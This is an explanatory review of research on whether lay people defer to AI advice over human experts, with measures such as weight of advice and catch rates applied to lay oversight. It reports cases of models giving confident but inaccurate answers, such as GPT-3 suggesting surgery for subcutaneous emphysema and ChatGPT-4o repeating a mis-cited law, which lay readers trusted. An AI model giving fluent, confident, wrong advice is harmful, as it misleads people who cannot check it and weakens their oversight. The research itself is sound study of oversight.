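# When lay overseers defer to AI over human experts, and what that means for oversight

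## What lay oversight asks of people and how deference is measured

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor what an AI system does and step in when it goes wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. Some overseers know the subject well, like a senior radiologist who audits an AI tool's readings of head scans, but others are lay people. When someone asks a chatbot about a symptom or a contract, they are usually the only person in a position to question the answer. Psychologists and computer scientists have mostly used experiments on how people take advice to study how well lay people do this.

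A patient on HealthTap, a website where registered doctors answer the public, asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the condition usually comes from a collapsed lung and is treated with a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model several generations behind today's, answered that surgery might improve the condition, though there was no guarantee. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) shows the two replies side by side. A reader without medical training cannot check either one against her own medical knowledge, so she has to judge them by their wording, the reasons given, and whatever she knows about who wrote them.

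A lay overseer is a person without expert knowledge of the subject whose judgement is supposed to catch a model's errors. There are three kinds. A *user* reads an answer for her own purposes and may notice something wrong. An *approver* signs off an output before it takes effect, as a clerk does when releasing a letter that a model drafted. A *rater* compares or scores a model's replies so that a developer can train the model on those judgements. A rater's mistake can therefore carry over into many later answers.

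Gaube and colleagues would not count every user as an overseer, because their definition requires that somebody assign the task deliberately. But they allow one person to be both user and overseer, and they list retraining among the ways to intervene, so a rater could count as an overseer. They also break monitoring into steps that show where a lay person is likely to struggle. The relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. In the HealthTap case, the doctor's reply includes the decisive cue, the collapsed lung, but it is hard to know what that implies about surgery.

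### When a check is worth having

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Occasionally disagreeing with the model is not enough. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. One overseer rejects a quarter of the answers regardless of quality, 5 wrong and 20 right. Of the 75 she accepts, 15 are wrong, the same one in five as before. Another overseer rejects 10 wrong answers and 8 right ones. Of the 82 he accepts, 10 are wrong, about one in eight.

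Two rates capture the difference. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI answers that an overseer rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right AI answers that an overseer rejects. For the indiscriminate overseer both are 25%. For her colleague they are 50% and 10%. A check improves the answers that pass through it only if the catch rate is higher than the false-alarm rate, in other words if the overseer disagrees more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. (What the check adds in total also depends on what replaces a rejected answer.)

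Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat this as a problem in signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they raise the alarm. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to the checking of AI-assisted work. With H for the catch rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

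sensitivity: d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

criterion: c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. The indiscriminate overseer has a sensitivity of 0, which means she cannot tell good answers from bad ones, while her colleague can, with a sensitivity of 1.28. Their criteria are 0.67 and 0.64 respectively, so they are almost equally reluctant to reject an answer.

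Reluctance to reject can be reasonable. In the same framework, the best threshold for rejecting is the ratio of right to wrong answers multiplied by the ratio of their stakes. With 80 right answers to 20 wrong ones and equal stakes, an overseer should reject only when what she sees is at least four times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If the stakes are four times as high for wrong answers, the threshold drops to one. So an overseer who accepts nearly everything from a reliable model may be careless or sensible, and we can't tell which from her acceptance rate alone.

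### The judge-adviser experiment

Most of the evidence on whom people believe comes from one experimental design, the judge-adviser system. Sniezek and Buckley set it out in 1995, and *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* describes it as the common framework for studying how people take advice. One person, the judge, gives a first answer, sees the answer an adviser reached independently, and then gives a final answer.

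In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off the person's actual weight. Some read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. They then estimated again, and an accurate final answer entered them into a raffle for a $10 bonus.

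The usual result of such an experiment is a number called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 120 has moved 20 of the 40 units towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.5. The weight is 0 if they ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. Logg and colleagues explain that people advised by a single randomly chosen person should generally move halfway, because averaging two independent guesses tends to cancel some of the error in each. People typically move only 30 to 35% of the way. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, likewise found that people tended to give their own opinion more weight than the adviser's.

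The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice and unstable when the two are close, so researchers trim extreme scores. It also doesn't account for accuracy. A weight of 0.5 towards advice of 140 improves the estimate if the true value is 130 but worsens it if the true value is 90. Averages can also hide differences between people, since a group's average is 0.5 whether everyone moves halfway towards the advice or half the group adopts it fully and the other half ignores it.

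In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) gave more than 1,100 crowdworkers identical advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human, on tasks such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. In the main experiments, participants changed their answers in only about a third to a half of cases. The label affected how often they changed their answers, but when they did, they used the advice in much the same way under either label.

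The first answer makes the design informative, because without it an experimenter cannot tell whether a person who ends up agreeing with the AI was persuaded or already thought so. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) adds that the person's own prediction gives a baseline, so researchers can compare the final decisions with those of the human alone, the AI alone and the best possible combination of the two. Asking for a first answer is also the least realistic part of the design, since few people write down their own diagnosis before asking a chatbot. In *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, Himmelstein and Budescu ask whether having to state a first answer changes how people revise.

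### Switches, choices and ratings

Many questions call for a yes-or-no answer rather than a number, such as whether a review is genuine or whether a lesion needs a biopsy. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for these questions. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer.

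*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) has enough data to show what these measures leave out. It pools ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. About 150 of them took part in medical studies of skin lesions or colonoscopies, and the rest judged things like hotel reviews, headlines, deepfake videos and the risk of rearrest. The AI advisers, which included specialised classifiers such as a logistic regression for rearrest, were right 77% of the time. People adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it disagreed and was wrong.

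Berger and colleagues assume in their model that people who initially agree with the AI keep their answer. Under that assumption, the study's averages fill in the basic table of reliance roughly as follows.

| Per 100 cases | Person accepts the AI's answer | Person rejects the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (77) | 63: justified acceptance | 14: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (23) | 13: over-reliance | 10: justified rejection |

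Over-reliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. The agreement fraction here is 76% and the switch fraction a little under 30%, and neither figure reveals whether people agreed and switched in the right places. The rows do. The catch rate is about 45% and the false-alarm rate about 18%, so these people could to some extent tell wrong answers from right ones. Even so, more than half of their rejections fell on right answers, simply because right answers were so much more common. (Berger and colleagues count the other way round: their "hit" is following right advice and their "false alarm" is following wrong advice.)

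The table doesn't show what people would have answered without the AI. Of the 13 wrong answers that people accepted, about 10 were ones they would have given anyway, and in only about 3 cases did someone give up a correct answer for the AI's. Both kinds of error are equally bad for the safety of the outcome, but only the 3 count as deference, which means adopting an adviser's answer in place of one's own or another adviser's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies. Ten scored only the final decision against the AI's correctness, as the table does, and ten also took the first answer into account.

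Other researchers let people choose an adviser. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, participants decided in advance whose estimate would determine their bonus pay. But choosing an adviser doesn't always mean giving its advice more weight. In the forecasting experiments of *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people tended to choose advisers that combined human and algorithmic input when they could, yet their choice of source made no difference to how they revised their forecasts. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that some findings about algorithms may contradict each other because some studies measure choice and others measure revision.

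The easiest measure is to ask people how much they trust the source, but it is also the weakest guide to oversight. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, while reliance is what a person does. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. The medical study by Shekar and colleagues uses ratings of this kind. Participants imagined being the patient and rated how far they would follow the advice, but nobody had to act on it.

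### Compared with whom?

Studies that find people "prefer AI" have compared it with one of three alternatives: the person's own judgement, another layperson or an expert. The choice of alternative makes a large difference. In the bonus experiment, Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to estimate where a US state ranked for departing airline passengers, with help from what they described as a sophisticated statistical model. Of those who could choose between the model and another participant, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% of those who could choose between the model and themselves. The task and the model were the same for both groups, so the difference of 22 percentage points came from the alternative. Neither figure shows whether people would have chosen the model over an airline analyst.

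In designs like the one Berger and colleagues analysed, people weigh AI advice only against their own first answer, so low uptake may reflect attachment to their own view more than suspicion of machines. Comparing the AI with another person avoids this problem, but that person is often not an expert. Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, listed earlier studies by how each had described its human adviser. People mostly leaned towards the human when the adviser was a physician or another kind of expert, but they leaned towards the algorithm when the adviser was "other people" or a fellow participant.

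Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight because it is said to come from an algorithm rather than a person. Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm less weight than a person of equal or lower accuracy. Both terms imply a misjudgement, which is not always warranted. When the algorithm's rival is a fellow participant, experimenters can hold accuracy equal, so any preference is a response to the source. They usually cannot do this when the rival is a doctor. Logg and colleagues point out that there is no clear standard for how much weight a single expert deserves, so a patient who sides with the doctor may not be making a mistake. The HealthTap reader faces this harder comparison, and the experiments closest to her situation are those in which the algorithm and the expert openly disagree. *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?* (Pal, Chua and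 Banerjee, 2025) tested such a disagreement over investment advice, but measured people's intentions rather than their actions.

### The label and the text

A chatbot's answer can persuade people because they know it comes from an AI or because of how it reads. Source-label experiments isolate the first effect by keeping the advice identical and varying only what people are told about who or what gave it. The advice may not come from an AI at all. The "algorithm" in the weight-guessing experiment was an average of 415 people's estimates, and the "AI" advice in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study came from about 50 human labellers per task. Such studies are good evidence of how the word "algorithm" affects people, but they cannot show the effect of fluent, well-organised prose.

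Shekar and colleagues tested both, with separate groups of lay participants who each read ten medical questions with one answer apiece. One experiment hid the source, so participants could judge only the text. On a five-point scale, they rated the trustworthiness of GPT-3's more accurate answers at 4.26 and the doctors' answers at 3.85. GPT-3's less accurate answers scored 4.06, which was not significantly different from the doctors' score. Neither length nor recognition of the source explains these ratings. Word counts did not differ significantly, and another group asked to guess who wrote each answer was right about half the time.

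In a further experiment, each participant was randomly assigned one label for all the answers, which said they came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The label hardly changed most ratings, but participants trusted GPT-3's more accurate answers most when they were labeled as a doctor's. Because people preferred the model's text but also preferred the doctor's label, a study that shows real chatbot answers under a chatbot label measures the combined effects of text and label, which may push ratings in opposite directions.

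Whether the label or the text matters more depends on the overseer's role. Users and approvers normally know they are reading a machine's output, so both influence them. A label doesn't help a rater choose between two replies from the same model, so the rater has to rely on the text.

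## The case that lay people defer to AI more readily than to experts

People who hold this view point out that lay readers often find a chatbot's answer at least as convincing as a professional's, and that people can give advice more weight just because it is described as coming from an algorithm. Many people also say they do what chatbots advise. If lay people defer to AI, they make poor overseers because they are most convinced by the answers they are supposed to question.

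### The pull of the word "algorithm"

The best-known evidence comes from experiments by Logg and colleagues that varied the stated source of advice. In the weight-guessing task (Experiment 1A), participants moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from earlier participants. The advice was almost exactly right, so those who relied on it more gave more accurate final answers.

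Logg and colleagues then tried tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In Experiment 1B, people forecast where ten songs would place on Billboard's Hot 100 chart. In Experiment 1C, they acted as matchmakers, predicting how attractive and funny a fictional Julia or Mike would find someone in a photograph, and how much the pair would enjoy dinner together. Experiment 2 used the weight-guessing task again, but this time the human adviser was a single other participant.

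| Experiment | Task | Participants | Human source named | Weight of advice, algorithm label | Weight of advice, person label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Body weight | 202 | Earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Song rankings | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 2 | Body weight | 154 | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

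About a third of the people in Experiment 2 chose their adviser before seeing any advice, and 75% of them picked the algorithm. In Experiment 1D, 119 researchers, recruited mostly through a judgement and decision making mailing list, wrongly predicted that people doing the matchmaking task would lean towards the human advisers. The lean they predicted was slightly larger than the one participants had shown towards the algorithm.

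In the airline-passenger task (Experiment 3), people's preference for the model was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another participant's. Confidence ratings suggest that this was because people trusted their own estimates more than others trusted a fellow participant's (2.86 versus 2.53). Confidence in the model was about the same in both groups, with averages of 3.80 and 3.72. This offers little protection to someone like the HealthTap reader, who has no estimate of her own.

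The human advisers in these experiments were ordinary participants rather than experts, except in Experiment 4, where some of the human advice came from entrants in a forecasting tournament. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer human experts to people like themselves, and that this preference may be stronger than any appreciation of algorithms.

Choosing an algorithm over a random stranger can also be sensible. In a follow-up with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the human adviser as one person drawn from a pool of 314, and the algorithm as based on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have moved their own estimates halfway towards the person's and all the way to the algorithm's. On average they moved 24% of the way towards the person's and 34% towards the algorithm's. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but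 undervalued it by much more.

### Chatbots against lawyers, doctors and an ethicist

To show that people favour AI over experts, a study must compare AI with real experts. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) put 18 legal questions to ChatGPT-4o and to three UK lawyers specialising in traffic, planning and property law. The questions drew on real posts in an online legal advice forum. Lay people in the UK then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

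In Experiment 1, 100 people each read nine answers from the model and nine from lawyers. The half who did not know who had written each answer gave the model's answers an average rating of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. The other half saw a label above each answer showing its source, and they rated the model's answers 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, which is not a significant difference. Experiment 2 repeated the hidden-source condition with 78 new participants and again found a preference for the model's answers, though a smaller one (7.08 against 6.82).

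In Experiment 3, another 110 people tried to tell who had written each text. They did slightly better than chance. Given one text of each kind, they would have rated the lawyer's as more likely to be by a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some readers in the hidden-source groups may therefore have suspected which answers came from a machine, but the preference still appeared.

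One of the traffic questions shows what a lay reader can miss. Someone asked about a father's ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT-4o repeated that name and said the section covers unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer instead presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which makes it an offence to breach a traffic order in force on a particular road. A reader without legal training has no reason to question the citation. But Schneiders and colleagues did not check the accuracy of either set of answers, so their results don't show that people preferred worse advice.

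Shekar and colleagues had four physicians grade 150 of GPT-3's medical answers, and 56% were rated accurate. The other 44% counted as inaccurate because most of each answer's grades were "maybe" or worse. Lay participants then read a selection of these answers and answers from doctors, without knowing the source. They judged 95% of the model's accurate answers valid, along with 87% of its inaccurate answers and 81% of the doctors' answers.

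If "not valid" counts as a rejection, these lay readers had a catch rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. That gives a sensitivity of about 0.5, well below the 1.28 of the better overseer in the earlier example. They also rejected doctors' answers (19%) more often than inaccurate answers from the model, although the difference was not statistically significant. This study is probably the most direct evidence for the view, because it combines real experts, graded errors and lay judges.

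One weakness of the study is that the four physicians knew they were grading AI answers, which may have made them harsher. When six other physicians graded both sets of answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and the doctors'. Lay readers who liked both equally may therefore have been right on average. And if some "inaccurate" answers were better than their grades, the true catch rate may be higher than 13%.

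Studies of moral advice have found similar results. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) showed 404 people a question from an advice column with replies from the columnist and ChatGPT. Participants found ChatGPT's reply more balanced, complete and empathetic. Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray later compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". According to Scientific American, 900 online evaluators rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The evaluators did not know who had written what. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports no significant difference on only one quality, perceived nuance.

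GPT-4o's training data may have included some of these columns, as Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. They avoided the problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a guide to style, so that differences in manner would matter less. Their main study had 642 lay participants in three groups:

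- People who saw only the dilemma preferred to get advice from an AI in 27.4% of cases and from a human expert in the rest.
- People who read both pieces of advice with the sources labelled found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases.
- People who read both without labels chose the AI's in 53.7% of cases.

The jump from 27% to 47% looks like people changing their minds after reading what the model could write, but some of it may come from the wording, because one group chose an adviser and the other judged which text was more useful. Comparing labelled with unlabelled advice avoids this problem and shows that naming the sources lowered preference for the model by about seven percentage points.

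### Do people act on what chatbots tell them?

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked 2,302 people in the UK for two to three weeks after a conversation with GPT-4o. Most spent 20 minutes discussing a problem with their health, career or relationships. They knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution. At the follow-up, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that had chatted with the model about hobbies and interests.

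For oversight, the more telling result is that Luettgau and colleagues found no reliable link between the stakes of a recommended action and whether people followed the advice. They estimated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each action was. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. An overseer ought to reject advice more readily when a wrong answer would do more harm, and these users do not seem to have done so. The evidence is only correlational, since nobody assigned people to serious or trivial problems.

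The study had no human adviser, so it cannot show that people follow AI more than they would follow a doctor or a careers counsellor. It also relied on people's own reports, which memory and a wish to please can distort. A high rate of following advice is not over-reliance if the advice is sound. A separate model screened every reply and replaced those it flagged as harmful, and a later manual review found potentially harmful advice in only 0.09% of replies. The study does establish that one labelled conversation can be enough for most people to say they acted on a chatbot's suggestions, despite a warning.

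### Why the model's answers persuade

Lay people may defer to AI more readily because it writes more fluently than experts. Participants in Shekar and colleagues' study rated their understanding of GPT-3's answers at around 4.5 out of 5, against 3.97 for the doctors' answers, even though the two sets did not differ significantly on a standard readability formula. Some of the doctors' replies contain misspellings and read like hurried notes, while GPT-3 wrote in clean, complete sentences.

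Ease of reading can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the legal study ChatGPT-4o's answers were harder to read than the lawyers'. They scored 72 on the Lix readability index ("very difficult"), while the lawyers' scored 57 ("difficult"). Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge, whereas language models' answers often sound confident. In both studies, people may have been responding to prose that looked competent, whether or not it was easy to follow.

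In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked 299 US adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing their source. Participants preferred GPT-4's evaluations to those of university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes that preference to style.

Answer length explains less than one might expect. People preferred ChatGPT-4o's answers, which averaged 124 words, to the lawyers', which averaged 170. Luettgau and colleagues found that the chatbot's messages were about as long for people who followed its advice as for those who didn't. People were more likely to follow advice when the conversation contained more concrete suggestions relative to its length, but the researchers did not vary this directly, so it may not be the cause.

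Apparent completeness fits the ratings better. Participants in the medical study rated GPT-3's accurate answers 4.03 out of 5 for being complete and satisfactory, compared with 3.55 for the doctors' answers. GPT-3's inaccurate answers scored 3.77, which was not significantly different from the doctors' score. But people who like an answer may rate it highly on everything, so these scores don't prove that participants liked the answers because they seemed complete. Lay readers also have trouble judging whether an answer is complete. GPT-3's one-sentence reply about lung surgery left out the collapsed lung, and only someone who already knew about the condition would notice.

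The remaining explanation is that people believe machines are objective. Logg and colleagues use the phrase "theory of machine" for people's beliefs about how algorithms and humans differ in the information they use, how they process it and the answers they produce. They suggest studying these beliefs in future research but did not test the idea themselves. When they asked 226 people what an algorithm was, the most common kind of answer (42%) mentioned mathematics, equations or calculation. The label made a similar difference to weight of advice for body weight (0.15), songs (0.16) and romantic attraction (0.12), though one would expect a much larger difference for body weight than for attraction if people deferred to algorithms because they seemed objective. A belief in objectivity also can't easily explain why people prefer a model's text when they don't know that a model wrote it.

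### Is a preference for the text a preference for AI?

The results that most clearly favour AI over professionals come from people who didn't know they were reading AI. When Schneiders and colleagues labelled the answers, the model lost its lead, mainly because the lawyers' ratings were 0.56 points higher than in the hidden-source group, while the model's were only 0.19 points higher. Schneiders and colleagues suspect that some people thought they ought to trust a lawyer. In the ethics study, labelling turned a slight preference for the model into a slight preference for Appiah. The preference for unlabelled AI answers looks more like deference to well-written text than to AI as such.

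The results from studies that hid the source are still informative about raters, who have only the text to judge by. The results from studies that labelled the source are a better guide to users and approvers, and they show people believing a chatbot about as readily as a professional, not more readily, as this view claims. Equal trust would still be worrying wherever the model is less reliable than the professional.

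Both studies also compared short written answers to a single question, a format that suits a language model but is unfamiliar to the professionals. Lawyers rarely give a client one unedited paragraph, and a doctor would normally ask some questions before advising a patient. The results therefore don't show whom people would believe after an actual consultation.

Ratings may not carry over into behaviour. Shekar and colleagues' participants trusted the model's accurate answers more than the doctors', but their ratings of how likely they would be to follow the advice did not differ significantly (4.00 for accurate AI answers, 3.85 for inaccurate ones and 3.68 for doctors). *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated a labelled chatbot well above lay human advisers but gave no more or less to charity after talking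 to it. People also do not accept everything a model writes. In an experiment by Landes and colleagues, cited in *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when its justification was poor. This finding is less reassuring when a wrong answer comes with a good justification.

Another limitation is that the experiments used GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are all well behind today's systems. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings to carry over because newer models still make things up. The preference for AI text probably does carry over, since newer models write at least as well. It may mislead people less, because accepting nearly everything becomes more reasonable as errors become rarer. But fewer errors would also give lay readers less practice at noticing them, and those that remain may be harder to see. None of the experiments with real experts tested these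 possibilities.

### What follows for lay oversight, on this view

Shekar and colleagues conclude that a layperson should not be the only check on medical advice, and that a physician should at least filter out inaccurate answers before patients see them. MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, which summarises the study, likewise recommends using AI systems only in collaboration with medical professionals. Having an expert check the answers instead of the reader would give up much of the low cost and speed that make chatbots attractive.

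Schneiders and colleagues would rather train lay readers, using short sessions like those that have helped people tell true headlines from false ones. They doubt that a one-line warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes does much good, since people rarely read or act on such notices. But the training they propose would teach people to recognise AI-written text, which is a different skill from recognising a wrong answer. A reader who knew that ChatGPT had written the reply would have found the traffic question just as hard.

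Logg and colleagues would like people to use algorithms more, because the advice in their experiments was good and people who deferred to it did better. They also warn that willing reliance on technology leaves people open to manipulation. Their results are compatible with the medical study's, since whether deference helps or harms depends on how accurate the source is. The pessimistic conclusion about lay oversight therefore rests more on how little people's trust fell when GPT-3's answers were inaccurate than on how much they trust AI.

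## The case that people still favour human experts

When people in Logg and colleagues' experiments gave more weight to an algorithm's advice, the alternative was mostly advice from fellow participants. When experimenters introduce the human adviser as an expert, people often give the human's advice more weight than the algorithm's, even if the advice is identical. On this view, lay people are warier of machines than of professionals. High ratings for unlabelled chatbot answers don't count against this view of users and approvers, because they normally know the source.

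### One forecast, two sources

Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods*, asked people to forecast stock prices and then adjust their forecasts after seeing advice. In the first study everyone saw the same advice, a single figure and a range, but one group read that it came from a human expert and the other that it came from a statistical forecasting method. Both groups' forecasts became more accurate, but people discounted the advice much more heavily when they thought it was statistical. This is algorithm aversion in the strict sense, since the supposed expert and method were equally accurate.

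In the second study, each participant had two sources of advice. Two statistical methods influenced people as much as two experts did, but when people had one of each, they attended much more to the expert. By analogy, someone who checks one chatbot against another may be less wary than someone who also has a doctor's opinion, though nobody in these studies used a chatbot.

### Medical AI and the unique patient

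*Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) reports ten experiments on whether people would accept diagnosis, screening or treatment from a computer instead of a human provider. People were less likely to use the automated service and would pay less for it, and they were reluctant in both real and hypothetical choices. In five of the experiments, participants knew that the human and the computer were equally accurate, so a belief that computers make more mistakes can't easily explain the result.

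Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is particular to a patient. Someone with an unusual medical history might accept that a computer is right about most people but doubt that it will be right about her. Consistent with this explanation, NYU Stern, Bonezzi's business school, reports that describing the care as personalised reduced the resistance and that adding input from a physician eliminated it.

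Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge's *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* found a second cause in five preregistered experiments with 2,699 people. People see algorithms as black boxes, but they also overestimate their understanding of how doctors make decisions. Some of the extra trust in doctors may therefore come from this overestimate.

Three of the ten experiments in the 2019 paper also varied how well the providers performed. Participants compared a human provider with either a second human or a computer on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant no preference and higher scores favoured the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed to the average scores when the second provider was a computer with the better record:

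| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker surgery | 5.25 | 5.48 |

Participants favoured the computer on all six averages. They leaned further towards a second human with the same advantage, and this difference is the resistance that Longoni and colleagues had reported. Pezzo and Beckstead put the effect of accuracy at two to three times that of provider type (partial eta squared, a measure of how much variation a factor explains, was 0.45 to 0.48 for accuracy and 0.13 to 0.22 for provider).

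Longoni and colleagues replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* (2020) that their claim was about choices where all else is equal, and that people weigh their resistance against other attributes such as performance. The two sides' positions are therefore similar. But a person asking a chatbot about a rash has no success rates to compare, so a general preference for humans may influence her more than it influenced participants in these three experiments.

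People can favour human experts without having seen the AI fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a separate aversion to algorithms in people who had watched one make mistakes.

### Identical health advice under different labels

Two more recent projects tested people who had heard of ChatGPT. For *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people four short exchanges from a supposed digital health platform, on quitting smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Participants read that the answers came from a licensed doctor, an AI chatbot, or a chatbot whose answers a doctor had revised. In fact, ChatGPT 3.5 had written all the answers, and a physician had edited and checked them.

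In the first study, participants rated advice labelled as a doctor's 0.28 standard deviations more reliable and 0.27 more empathetic than advice labelled as a chatbot's. In the second, which used a representative UK sample, they were also more willing to follow the advice labelled as a doctor's, by at least 0.31 standard deviations. They found the advice equally easy to understand under all three labels, so they did not rate AI advice lower on everything.

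Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, varied the advice as well as its labelled source. They randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to read advice attributed to a licensed nurse replying through a patient portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. Each participant read three conversations between that source and a fictional patient: a low-risk one about eating eggs while trying to lower cholesterol, a high-risk one about going to the emergency room with chest discomfort, and a morally sensitive one about freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The researchers had ChatGPT write the conversations and then edited them.

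In the first two scenarios, half the participants read advice that matched common expectations, such as cutting saturated fat or seeking emergency care. The other half read accurate but surprising advice, such as eating full-fat dairy and fewer carbohydrates, or managing acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Participants rated how credible the advice was and whether the patient should take it.

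| | Credibility (1 to 5) | Patient should take it (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 3.53 | 3.36 |
| AI nurse | 3.13 | 3.20 |
| ChatGPT | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Intuitive advice | 3.46 | 3.40 |
| Counterintuitive advice | 3.12 | 3.12 |

Landrum and colleagues conclude that the message mattered more than the source. Their results support this for whether the patient should take the advice, where partial eta squared was 0.05 for intuitiveness and 0.01 for source, but the two factors had equal effects on credibility, at 0.03. Participants preferred the human nurse by about the same amount whether the advice was intuitive or surprising and whether the risk was low or high. Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not help, since the AI nurse scored no better than ChatGPT.

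Higher stakes did make people more sceptical of surprising advice. They rated it 0.20 points less credible in the cholesterol scenario and 0.48 points less credible in the chest-pain scenario, whatever the source. Caution about chest pain is sensible, but these readers rated correct advice lower because it sounded wrong to them.

The egg-freezing advice came in a neutral, a conservative-leaning and a liberal-leaning version. Participants found the conservative version less credible than the other two, and they again preferred the human nurse. Landrum and colleagues had expected people to see the AI sources as less politically biased than the nurse, but participants did not.

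Both projects tested only the effect of the label, using text that a model had largely written, so they don't show whether people would have preferred text written by a nurse or doctor. Shekar and colleagues' results suggest they might not have, since readers in that study liked the model's text at least as well as the doctors'.

### Does a human in the loop restore trust?

If people distrust AI because it lacks a professional's judgement, a professional's involvement should reassure them. It did in Longoni and colleagues' work, but not in two later studies. Reis and colleagues' participants rated advice that a doctor had supposedly revised no higher than advice from the chatbot alone. In *The Psychological Inference That Drives AI Credibility* (2026), people read the same investment report under one of four labels and found it least credible when the label said a human had supervised the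 AI.

Distrust of AI can extend to professionals who use it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a doctor whose description either said they used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment or did not mention AI. Any mention of AI lowered ratings of the doctor's competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 points to 3.16 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis.

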